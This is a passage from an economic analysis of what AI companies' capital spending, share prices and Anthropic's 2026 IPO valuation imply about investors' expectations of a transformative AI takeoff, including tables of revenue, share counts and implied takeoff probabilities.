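| Capital spending by the five companies | $155 billion | $226 billion | $381 billion | $755 billion | $1,090 billion |
| Relative to American output | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 per cent of output in the late 1990s. The forecast for 2026 dates from May. In July, Fortune and SiliconANGLE reported that Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet had raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, which brings the total to roughly $795 billion. Wachter and Wachter estimated the 2027 figure themselves because none of the companies had issued formal guidance.

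The calculation assumes that the companies' $155 billion of spending in 2022 just replaced the quarter of their AI equipment that wore out each year, so they needed $620 billion of equipment. Suppose they now want *X* times as much. Between 2024 and 2027 they would have to replace a year's wear on the old stock ($155 billion), buy the extra equipment ($620 billion × (*X* − 1)), and replace three years' wear on the larger stock ($465 billion × *X*). Their actual and projected spending over those years is $2,452 billion, which makes *X* about 2.7. In the model, companies want equipment in proportion to how productive they think AI is, so they must think AI's productivity has risen about 2.7-fold.

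AI produced about 3 per cent of American output before the boom, so a 2.7-fold rise adds about 5 per cent to output. To allow for further breakthroughs, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 per cent chance of another 2.7-fold jump in 2029 and again in 2030.

| Further jumps | Probability | Extra output by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
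| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Spending data support only the first row. The paper assumes the 50 per cent chance to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, so companies' budgets do not show that managers put the chance of the last row's outcome at one in four. Even that outcome, which the paper labels "singularity", falls just short of a takeoff by Christiano's test. If all the extra output arrived within four years, on top of ordinary growth of 3.5 per cent a year, output would rise 1.8-fold rather than double.

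For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter use share prices. The S&P 500 traded at about 94 times its dividends in May, which suggests that Chen's multiples of 10 to 27 are useful only for comparing one kind of share with another. If investors require a return of nearly 8 per cent a year after inflation, dividends have to grow by about 7 per cent a year to justify that price. The model produces such growth if AI productivity has a 4 per cent chance each year of jumping 2.7-fold. But the required return includes an assumed 5-point premium for the risk of holding shares. With a 3-point premium, the chance would be under 3 per cent. Companies also return a lot of cash by buying back their own shares, so looking at dividends alone overstates how much the market depends on growth.

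Wachter and Wachter disagree with Chen about how AI changes the return investors demand. In their model, AI shares do best when everyone is getting richer, which makes them poor insurance. With γ at 3, once AI dominates the economy, the safe interest rate rises by about half a percentage point and the extra return investors demand on shares by about 3 points. That would push share prices down, whereas Chen's insurance motive pushes AI shares up. Which effect is stronger depends on whether shareholders expect to gain or lose from AI.

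Companies might also spend heavily because they fear falling behind. Suppose a search company's existing business is worth $2 trillion, and its managers think rivals will take a tenth of it unless the company spends $150 billion on AI. The spending would save $200 billion, so it is worthwhile even if AI creates no new profit for the industry. A race can lead companies to spend more in total than the prize is worth. If five companies compete for a $1 trillion prize and each thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of winning, each might spend up to $300 billion, for a total of $1.5 trillion.

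*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) describes a race of this kind from 2023 among Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, with Apple as a cautious exception. Wachter and Wachter accept that a race or overoptimism would make their estimate too high. They repeat the calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor, and find that the required rise in productivity ranges from twofold for Amazon to sixfold for Oracle. This addresses the objection that the companies are counting the same customers several times, but not the objection that they are spending to protect what they already have. The estimate would be too low if managers were cautious or if companies held back investment to keep prices high.

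Spending and share prices are not independent evidence either. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) measures how closely each company's shares had moved with AI by September 2025. Companies one standard deviation higher on this measure later had about 9.6 per cent more capital spending than companies that had spent the same amount the year before. Investors and managers may have been responding to the same good information or to the same enthusiasm. A high share price also makes it cheaper for a company to raise money and build.

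### How AI shares moved in 2026

AI companies' shares moved in different directions on 8 September, the first trading day after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had achieved AGI. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15 per cent, and the Japanese investment company SoftBank rose 2 per cent, but Nvidia fell 2 per cent. One might expect shares across the industry to move together if investors learned that a takeoff was closer. An analyst quoted by Roytburg pointed out that the gains went to companies that depend heavily on OpenAI, which had just retaken the lead from its rivals. Nvidia is so much larger than CoreWeave that its shareholders probably lost more than CoreWeave's gained.

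This is weak evidence about takeoff in either direction. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra five days earlier, so Huang's announcement contained little news. He also sells the chips that train such models.

The sell-off of autumn 2026 was much larger, but investors were reacting to several kinds of news. On 5 November the S&P 500 fell 4.4 per cent after midterm voters backed limits on data centres (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months as data centre backlash*). An index of chip companies fell by as much as 11.2 per cent during the day. Analysts at UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30 per cent of the data-centre capacity expected to open in the United States in 2028 (The Korea Times, 2026, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*).

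A delay in profits alone can cause a fall of that size. If all of a company's profits arrive two years later than expected and investors discount them at 10 per cent a year, its shares lose 17 per cent of their value, even if nobody has changed their mind about how capable AI will become. AI shares fell sharply on the same day that METR published its evidence of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, one of the strongest signs of faster progress.

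The Nasdaq Composite fell another 5.3 per cent on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. CBS News' *Stocks enter correction territory, driven by a deepening tech rout* (2026) mentions worries about data-centre construction and tighter rules on chip exports. Nvidia had lost more than a quarter of its value since earlier in the month, partly because of a scandal involving Huang.

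Shares then recovered some of their losses, but fell again on news about revenue. On 4 December, Nvidia fell 7.8 per cent after reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 per cent below its target, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble*. Government bond yields fell too. Shares and yields would both be expected to fall if investors had become less confident of a takeoff, but a surprisingly weak employment report the same day could explain the fall in yields by itself.

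The Nasdaq Composite closed at 24,187 on 4 December 2026, about 7 per cent above its 20 November close and up 4.1 per cent for the year, according to figures in La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 12/4/2026* (2026). More companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell, which suggests that investors were worried about AI companies in particular rather than shares in general.

### Bubble or small chance of a huge payoff

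Many commentators read these prices as a bubble. Wang and Chen define a bubble as the part of a price that expected future payments cannot justify, often because buyers hope to sell to someone else for more. Even well-informed investors may hold such an asset if the bubble grows fast enough to offset the risk that it will burst. If they require a return of 8 per cent and see a 10 per cent chance of a burst each year, the bubble has to grow by 20 per cent in every year it survives (1.08 / 0.9 = 1.2).

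A small but rising chance of a huge payoff can also look like a bubble. Suppose an AI company would earn 100 times its normal profits after a takeoff, and investors raise their estimate of the chance of a takeoff from 1 per cent to 2, then 4, then 8. Ignoring discounting, its shares would be worth about 2, 3, 5 and 9 times what they would be with no chance of takeoff. The price would rise by about 50, 66 and then 80 per cent, and a statistical test for explosive price growth might well classify this as a bubble. If investors then halved their estimate to 4 per cent, the shares would fall by about 44 per cent, and many people would say the bubble had burst.

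Waiting to see whether the profits arrive does not settle whether investors judged the odds correctly either. If a takeoff has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, there is a 90 per cent chance that ten years will pass without one and a 60 per cent chance that fifty will, so investors who were right about the odds would probably appear wrong for decades.

The economist Eugene Fama pointed out that any test of whether a price is too high also tests the model used to estimate the right price. If AI shares look expensive, investors may be wrong, or the model may leave out a valuable but unlikely outcome. No statistical test can distinguish between these explanations without an independent estimate of how likely that outcome is.

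Evidence about particular companies can still narrow the dispute. Wang and Chen divide the industry into layers and find the strongest support for stock prices among large suppliers of chips and computing, which already have high revenues and profit margins. They see more signs of a bubble in speculative data-centre projects, AI applications with thin profits and some highly valued private companies. They also warn about circular financing. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory that spends the money on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales although no outside customer has paid.

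A crash would not prove that the optimism had been wasted, because in Caballero's model only an early crash undoes the boom. Once companies have built enough, a crash lowers share prices but leaves the data centres in place, so the economy can stay on the high-investment path even though many shareholders lose money.

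## What the valuations of AI labs imply

Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and at $1.5 trillion when it went public fourteen months later. They may have been paying partly for the chance that AI will come to run much of the economy, or just for a software company whose sales had grown even faster than its valuation. The table compares the valuations of Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI, with each company's revenue at about the same time.

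| Date | Valuation | Value | Revenue at a yearly rate | Value divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Anthropic, private funding round | $183 billion | $5.5 billion | 33 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI, private funding round | $852 billion | Over $20 billion (2025) | Under 43 |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, private funding round | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, reported as sought | $1.4 trillion | $50 to $70 billion | 20 to 28 |
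| 18 November 2026 | Anthropic, offer price | $1.5 trillion | $81 billion | 19 |
| 4 December 2026 | Anthropic, market price | $2.3 trillion | $81 billion (October) | 28 |

OpenAI's figures are less certain because it has not published a prospectus. In September, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion that month. This is hard to reconcile with the later reports of about $50 billion at the end of November, unless the two figures count different things.

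Between September 2025 and its listing, Anthropic's value rose about eightfold and its revenue about fifteenfold, so investors paid less for each dollar of sales. If they had taken every jump in sales as a sign of a coming takeoff, they would probably have paid more for each dollar. The ratio of value to revenue rose again after the listing, but the latest revenue figure is from October, and sales have probably grown since.

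### Why Anthropic's offer had two values

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the planned range of $70 to $78 (Anthropic, 2026). They opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $97.17, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). They fell to $73.85 on 25 November, then rose to a record $122.18 on 3 December, when CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* put the company's value at roughly $1.63 trillion. A day later they were trading at $126, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*.

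In the week before the sale, news reports gave Anthropic's value at the top of the planned price range as either $1.02 trillion or $1.4 trillion. The lower figure, as Singh explains in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, counts only the 13.09 billion shares that Anthropic expected to exist after the offering, at $78 each. The higher, "fully diluted" figure counts about 18 billion shares, including some that do not exist yet. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) gives a breakdown for the final terms, and its total matches the $1.5 trillion that other outlets reported.

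| Shares | Number | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| In existence after the offering | 13.20 billion | $1,096 billion |
| Employees' options to buy shares, at $2.91 on average | 1.77 billion | $147 billion |
| Shares promised to employees who stay long enough | 1.07 billion | $89 billion |
| Set aside for future grants | 2.05 billion | $170 billion |
| Total | 18.09 billion | $1,501 billion |

An estimate of what investors think the whole business is worth should include the options and promised shares, since their owners will also share in the profits. The 2.05 billion shares set aside belong to nobody yet, and Anthropic will presumably use them to pay for future work, so they are more like a future cost than part of today's value. Counting the options and promised shares but not the shares set aside, the company was worth about $1.33 trillion at the offer price.

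The choice of share count also affects comparisons over time. The price per share rose 32 per cent, from the equivalent of $58.90 that investors paid in May to $78. The May valuation of $965 billion must have counted about 16.4 billion shares, more than the $1.02 trillion figure does, so comparing the two totals shows a rise of only 6 per cent.

### Revenue, losses and commitments

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, before it had finished its third-quarter accounts. It added those accounts in an amendment on 2 November and updated its spending commitments on 10 November, which is one reason press totals differ. The table combines figures that several news organisations took from the filings. The first-quarter column is the totals minus the later quarters.

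| 2026 | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.5 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | About 130% | 144% | 47% |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Net loss | $14.4 billion | $66.3 billion | $23.3 billion |

Anthropic's net losses of $104 billion in nine months are a poor measure of how its business is doing. About $94 billion of them came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If a $1 billion note converts into shares that are now worth $10 billion, the company has to record a $9 billion loss, even though it hasn't paid anyone. Most of the reported loss therefore arose because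 investors had become more optimistic about Anthropic. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) mistakenly attributes the loss mostly to computing costs.

The operating results are a better guide. Anthropic roughly broke even excluding these revaluations, but its third-quarter profit disappeared mainly because it bought $5 billion of computing power on short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones. Over the nine months, it spent 57 per cent of its revenue on computing and infrastructure.

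Growth slowed in the third quarter but remained very fast. Anthropic's run rate reached $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). At that monthly growth rate, sales would rise by almost half each quarter, about as fast as they did from July to September. newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* reports that five customers account for a quarter of revenue, and that Anthropic warns investors its growth may partly reflect an early phase of adoption.

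Anthropic has also promised to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 and much of the rest spread over the years to 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The total was $895.4 billion a week earlier. Both figures exclude arrangements without a fixed price, which could cost another $150 billion to $175 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

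### What a price of $1.4 trillion requires

Anthropic would have been worth $1.4 trillion at $78 a share, fully diluted, and OpenAI reportedly sought the same valuation. To see how successful a company must be to justify that value, suppose that investors want a return of 12 per cent a year, that the company pays no dividends and issues no more shares, and that it is a mature business after ten years.

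A valuation of $1.4 trillion that grows 12 per cent a year reaches $4.35 trillion in ten years. If investors then value the company at 25 times its yearly profit, it has to make $174 billion a year in profit. If it keeps 25 cents of each dollar of sales as profit, it needs yearly revenue of about $700 billion.

Amazon and Walmart, the world's two largest companies by sales, each take in roughly $700 billion a year, although they keep much less of it as profit. To reach $700 billion, Anthropic's run rate would have to grow eight- to ninefold, or 24 per cent a year for ten years. Amazon's sales grew by about 21 per cent a year over the decade to 2025, starting from $107 billion. If Anthropic kept adding $10 billion to its run rate every month, it would reach $700 billion in a little over five years.

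The answer depends a good deal on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Revenue needed after ten years | Growth needed each year | Share of 2025 world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% return, 25 times profit, 25% margin | $0.7 trillion | 24% | 0.6% |
| Same, but a 15% return | $0.9 trillion | 27% | 0.8% |
| Same, but 18 times profit | $1.0 trillion | 28% | 0.8% |
| Same, but a 15% margin | $1.2 trillion | 30% | 1.0% |
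| 15% return, 18 times profit, 15% margin | $2.1 trillion | 38% | 1.8% |

Even the last row describes the most successful company in history, not an economy run by AI. The percentages overstate the company's importance, partly because world output will be larger in ten years. At the early December market price of $2.3 trillion, fully diluted, the assumptions in the first row require revenue of about $1.1 trillion, or growth of 30 per cent a year.

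Anthropic's managers seem to expect faster growth than the first row requires, at least for the next few years. About $450 billion of the company's commitments fall due before the end of 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year. If computing kept taking 57 per cent of revenue, revenue would have to average about $185 billion a year. A company that grew steadily by 24 per cent a year from $81 billion would average only about $130 billion. But Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it sold any shares to the public, so it could meet its commitments for some time even if revenue grew more slowly than expected.

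### Adding a takeoff

Now suppose that a takeoff happens within the ten years, and AI companies earn $18 trillion a year from work that people do now. If the world's workers receive half of world output, that is about three tenths of their earnings. A company that took a fifth of the $18 trillion would have revenue of $3.6 trillion. With the same 25 per cent margin and 25 times profit, it would be worth $22.5 trillion in ten years, or $7.2 trillion today at a 12 per cent return.

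The price should then lie between $7.2 trillion and what the company would be worth without a takeoff, depending on how likely investors think a takeoff is. Turned round, this gives the implied probability:

probability = (price − value without takeoff) / (value with takeoff − value without takeoff)

If a company would be worth $1 trillion without a takeoff, a price of $1.4 trillion implies a takeoff probability of 0.4 / 6.2, or about 6 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for other no-takeoff values and for a smaller and a much larger payoff.

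| Value today if a takeoff were certain | Otherwise worth $1.4 trillion | Otherwise worth $1 trillion | Otherwise worth $0.5 trillion | Otherwise worth nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.6 trillion (shareholders keep only half the gains) | 0% | 15% | 29% | 39% |
| $7.2 trillion (AI earns $18 trillion a year) | 0% | 6% | 13% | 19% |
| $40 trillion (AI earns $100 trillion a year) | 0% | 1% | 2% | 3% |

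The same price is consistent with a probability of takeoff anywhere from zero to almost two in five. The larger the payoff from a takeoff, the lower the probability investors need to justify the price. By Davidson's figures, $18 trillion a year is closer to the beginning of a takeoff than to its end, so an investor who imagined a complete takeoff might have the last row in mind.

Most investors would think Anthropic is worth something without a takeoff, since it already sells tens of billions of dollars' worth of software a year. But reasonable people could disagree about whether that value is $0.5 trillion or $1.4 trillion, and this difference alone moves the implied chance of a takeoff from 13 per cent to zero. In early December, stock analysts' price targets ranged from $90 a share at HSBC to $181.90 at Singular Research, according to MarketBeat.

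The share price has moved too much for these figures to measure investors' beliefs reliably. If Anthropic is worth $1 trillion without a takeoff and $7.2 trillion with one, the implied probability of a takeoff was about 6 per cent at the low of 25 November and 21 per cent nine days later. Investors are more likely to have changed their minds that quickly about Anthropic's ordinary prospects, or about how much risk they wanted to take, than about the chance of a takeoff.

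### What hides a takeoff from the price

Competition could pass most of the gains to customers. If several companies offered equally good AI workers, they would have to cut their prices to little more than the cost of running the AI. A company that still took a fifth of the $18 trillion but kept only 5 per cent of its revenue as profit would be worth about $1.4 trillion today, even if a takeoff were certain. If it would be worth the same without a takeoff, we can't tell from its price whether investors expect one.

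Suppliers could take a large share too, because chips and electricity would be scarce in a takeoff. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business, which is both a competitor and one of its main suppliers, up to $120.5 billion for computing over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

Governments might not let a few companies keep such profits. Anthropic lists special taxes on AI among the risks to its business, and a government that considered AI vital to national security could take control of the company. If AI destroyed most jobs, voters who had lost theirs would have a strong reason to demand both measures.

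Shareholders would also get nothing if AI killed everyone. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also warns that AI might improve itself too quickly for the company to test and safeguard each new model. Yet it promises to help "bring forth an age of miracles", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) reports, and expects AI to disrupt the economy on a larger scale than earlier technologies did. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk, so these warnings are not forecasts. But an investor who took them seriously would multiply the payoff from a takeoff by the probability of surviving it.

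Even in a good takeoff, the people who control Anthropic might choose not to maximise profits. The company's charter requires its directors to weigh shareholders' interests against those of everyone its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. Public shareholders could not overrule either side.

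This control could cost shareholders a great deal. On the day of the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to make its systems safe, and that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If he means it, Anthropic might pause just when a less cautious rival could win the market. Its founders might also decide to give AI's benefits away cheaply. But a cautious company might be more likely to avoid a disaster that would wipe out its shareholders, so the control could either raise or lower the share price.

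OpenAI capped its early investors' returns and warned them that it might be hard to know what role money would play after AGI. It has since dropped the cap.

A takeoff would probably also raise interest rates, for the reasons Chow and colleagues give, and investors would then pay less for each dollar of profit. At 10 times profit instead of 25, the company would be worth $2.9 trillion today if a takeoff were certain, rather than $7.2 trillion. If it would be worth $1 trillion without a takeoff, a price of $1.4 trillion would then imply a 21 per cent chance of takeoff instead of 6 per cent.

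Together, these effects can mean that a strong belief in takeoff barely raises a company's price. Suppose investors see a 20 per cent chance of a takeoff. In a quarter of takeoffs everyone dies, and in another quarter governments take the profits. In the remaining half the company is worth $7.2 trillion, but its shareholders have become so rich that a dollar is worth only a third as much to them. The chance of takeoff then contributes 0.2 × 0.5 × $7.2 trillion / 3 = $0.24 trillion to the price. If the company is worth $1 trillion without a takeoff, the other 80 per cent of futures contribute $0.8 trillion. The price is therefore $1.04 trillion, only 4 per cent more than if they saw no chance of one. An analyst who used the simple formula would infer a probability of 0.6 per cent.

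### What inflates the price

Investors who fear losing their income may buy AI shares as insurance and pay more than the companies' expected profits justify, as Chen's model suggests. Share prices can also be high for reasons unrelated to takeoff.

Some of Anthropic's largest investors are also its suppliers. When the company listed, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Broadcom, Taiwan's TSMC and two other chipmakers bought $26 billion of its shares in a separate sale, at the same price as the public. A supplier can profit from such a purchase even if the shares are overpriced. Suppose a chipmaker buys $1 billion of shares, and Anthropic spends the money on that company's chips, which cost $400 million to make. If Anthropic would not otherwise have bought those chips, the shares have in effect cost the chipmaker $400 million, and it profits if they are worth more than that. But the public bought far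 more shares than the suppliers did, and the shares now trade above the price the suppliers paid.

Few of Anthropic's shares are available to trade. In its closing announcement, Anthropic (2026) put the number sold to the public at 1.127 billion, about 8 per cent of all its shares. Most of the other owners had agreed not to sell for a time. On an average day, investors traded 244 million shares, more than a fifth of those sold to the public.

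When few shares are for sale, the most optimistic investors set the price. Suppose 100 investors each want one share, and the most pessimistic would pay $51, the next $52, and so on up to $150. Fifty shares would sell for about $101 each, because that is the highest price at which 50 investors would buy. Eight shares would sell for about $143 each, even though the investors' opinions are the same. Pessimists could push the price down by borrowing shares and selling them, but that is expensive when most owners cannot lend theirs.

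Enthusiasm probably played a part too. Anthropic aimed to sell about 20 per cent of the offering to individual investors, compared with the usual 5 to 10 per cent, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica*. Investors ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer, although they often order more than they want when they expect to receive only part of their order. PitchBook, which analyses private companies, estimated a fair price of $79 a share, according to The National. That is close to the offer price but well below the early December share price.

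### Transformation or fast-growing software

People who think these prices reflect a significant chance of transformation can point to Anthropic's own plans. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as relying on recursive self-improvement, and says the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Anyone who buys the shares is therefore investing in a plan to start the feedback loop that could produce a fast takeoff.

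The size of the payoff also supports this reading. An investor who sees a 5 per cent chance of a takeoff worth $7.2 trillion should value that chance at $360 billion, about a quarter of a $1.4 trillion price. If the chance is one in five, as Erdil estimates for an intelligence explosion before 2029, it would be worth slightly more than $1.4 trillion, provided shareholders could be sure of collecting the gains. Professional investors read the same news as everyone else, so they probably give such outcomes some weight.

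Investors who expect only software-like growth could still value Anthropic at $1.4 trillion, without assuming a takeoff. The company has just multiplied its revenue twelvefold in a year, and it needs to grow by 24 per cent a year to justify that valuation. Some investors think the price already reflects even ordinary success. *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) quotes one who thinks Anthropic could do exceptionally well and still not be worth more than $1.4 trillion.

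Investors' statements rarely make clear how much of the economy they expect AI to run. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, quotes a fund manager who expects Anthropic to take "a large slice of the opportunity". The opportunity could be the market for office software or most of the world's paid work.

The software reading explains the offer price more easily than the price of $126 a share. The offer price requires growth close to what Amazon has managed, while $126 requires 30 per cent annual growth for ten years, which is still well below the company's own recent pace. Investors could be assigning a modest probability to takeoff at either price, but neither price requires it.

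### Evidence that would separate the two

The most useful evidence would come from days when news about takeoff and news about revenue conflict. For example, Anthropic might report that AI had doubled the pace of its research again while its sales had stopped growing. If its shares rose, investors would seem to care about more than the next few years' revenue. If instead sales beat expectations, the newest models were hardly better than the last, and the shares rose, that would support the software reading.

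The first weeks of trading offer only ambiguous examples. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers describing theoretical attacks on two widely used encryption algorithms, a sign of greater capability with no immediate effect on sales. The shares gained about 16 per cent that day, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). But investors may have been thinking of the security products the company could sell. CoinGape's *Anthropic Stock Surges Nearly 9%, Reaches New All-Time High* gives another reason they had to buy. J.P. Morgan expected Anthropic to join the Nasdaq 100, which would require funds that copy the index to buy its shares.

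On 4 December, when reports of OpenAI's disappointing revenue sent Nvidia down 7.8 per cent, Anthropic was trading about 4 per cent higher. If investors had taken the reports as a sign of weak demand for AI generally, Anthropic should have fallen too. Perhaps they thought it was winning OpenAI's customers, in which case its rise would reflect expected market share and would not be evidence about takeoff.

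Investors will soon learn more about how much the scarcity of shares has raised the price. The first shares held under agreements not to sell were due to be released on 15 December, and more will follow around Anthropic's first earnings reports. If the price falls sharply on those dates without other news, the shortage had been raising it, and any probability calculated from the December price was too high.

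Long-dated options could help test the shortest forecasts. Suppose that by the end of 2028 everyone can see that a takeoff is under way. On the same assumptions as before, Anthropic would then be worth about $9 trillion, or nearly $500 a share. An option to buy a share for $400 then would pay nearly $100, so investors who saw a one in five chance of this would pay up to $20 for it. But if the share price typically swings by 70 per cent a year, the standard pricing formula values the same option at about $14 without any takeoff. Analysts would therefore need to compare options to buy at many different prices. A real chance of takeoff should appear as a cluster of likely share prices around $500, separate from the ordinary range.

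A second listed laboratory would help as well. Altman says OpenAI delayed its listing to deal with safety concerns, but it may go public as early as 2027. Once both companies trade, news that raises one's share price and lowers the other's is probably about which of them will win customers. If both prices rise along with chipmakers' shares and long-term real interest rates, that would be much harder to explain without a greater expectation of takeoff.
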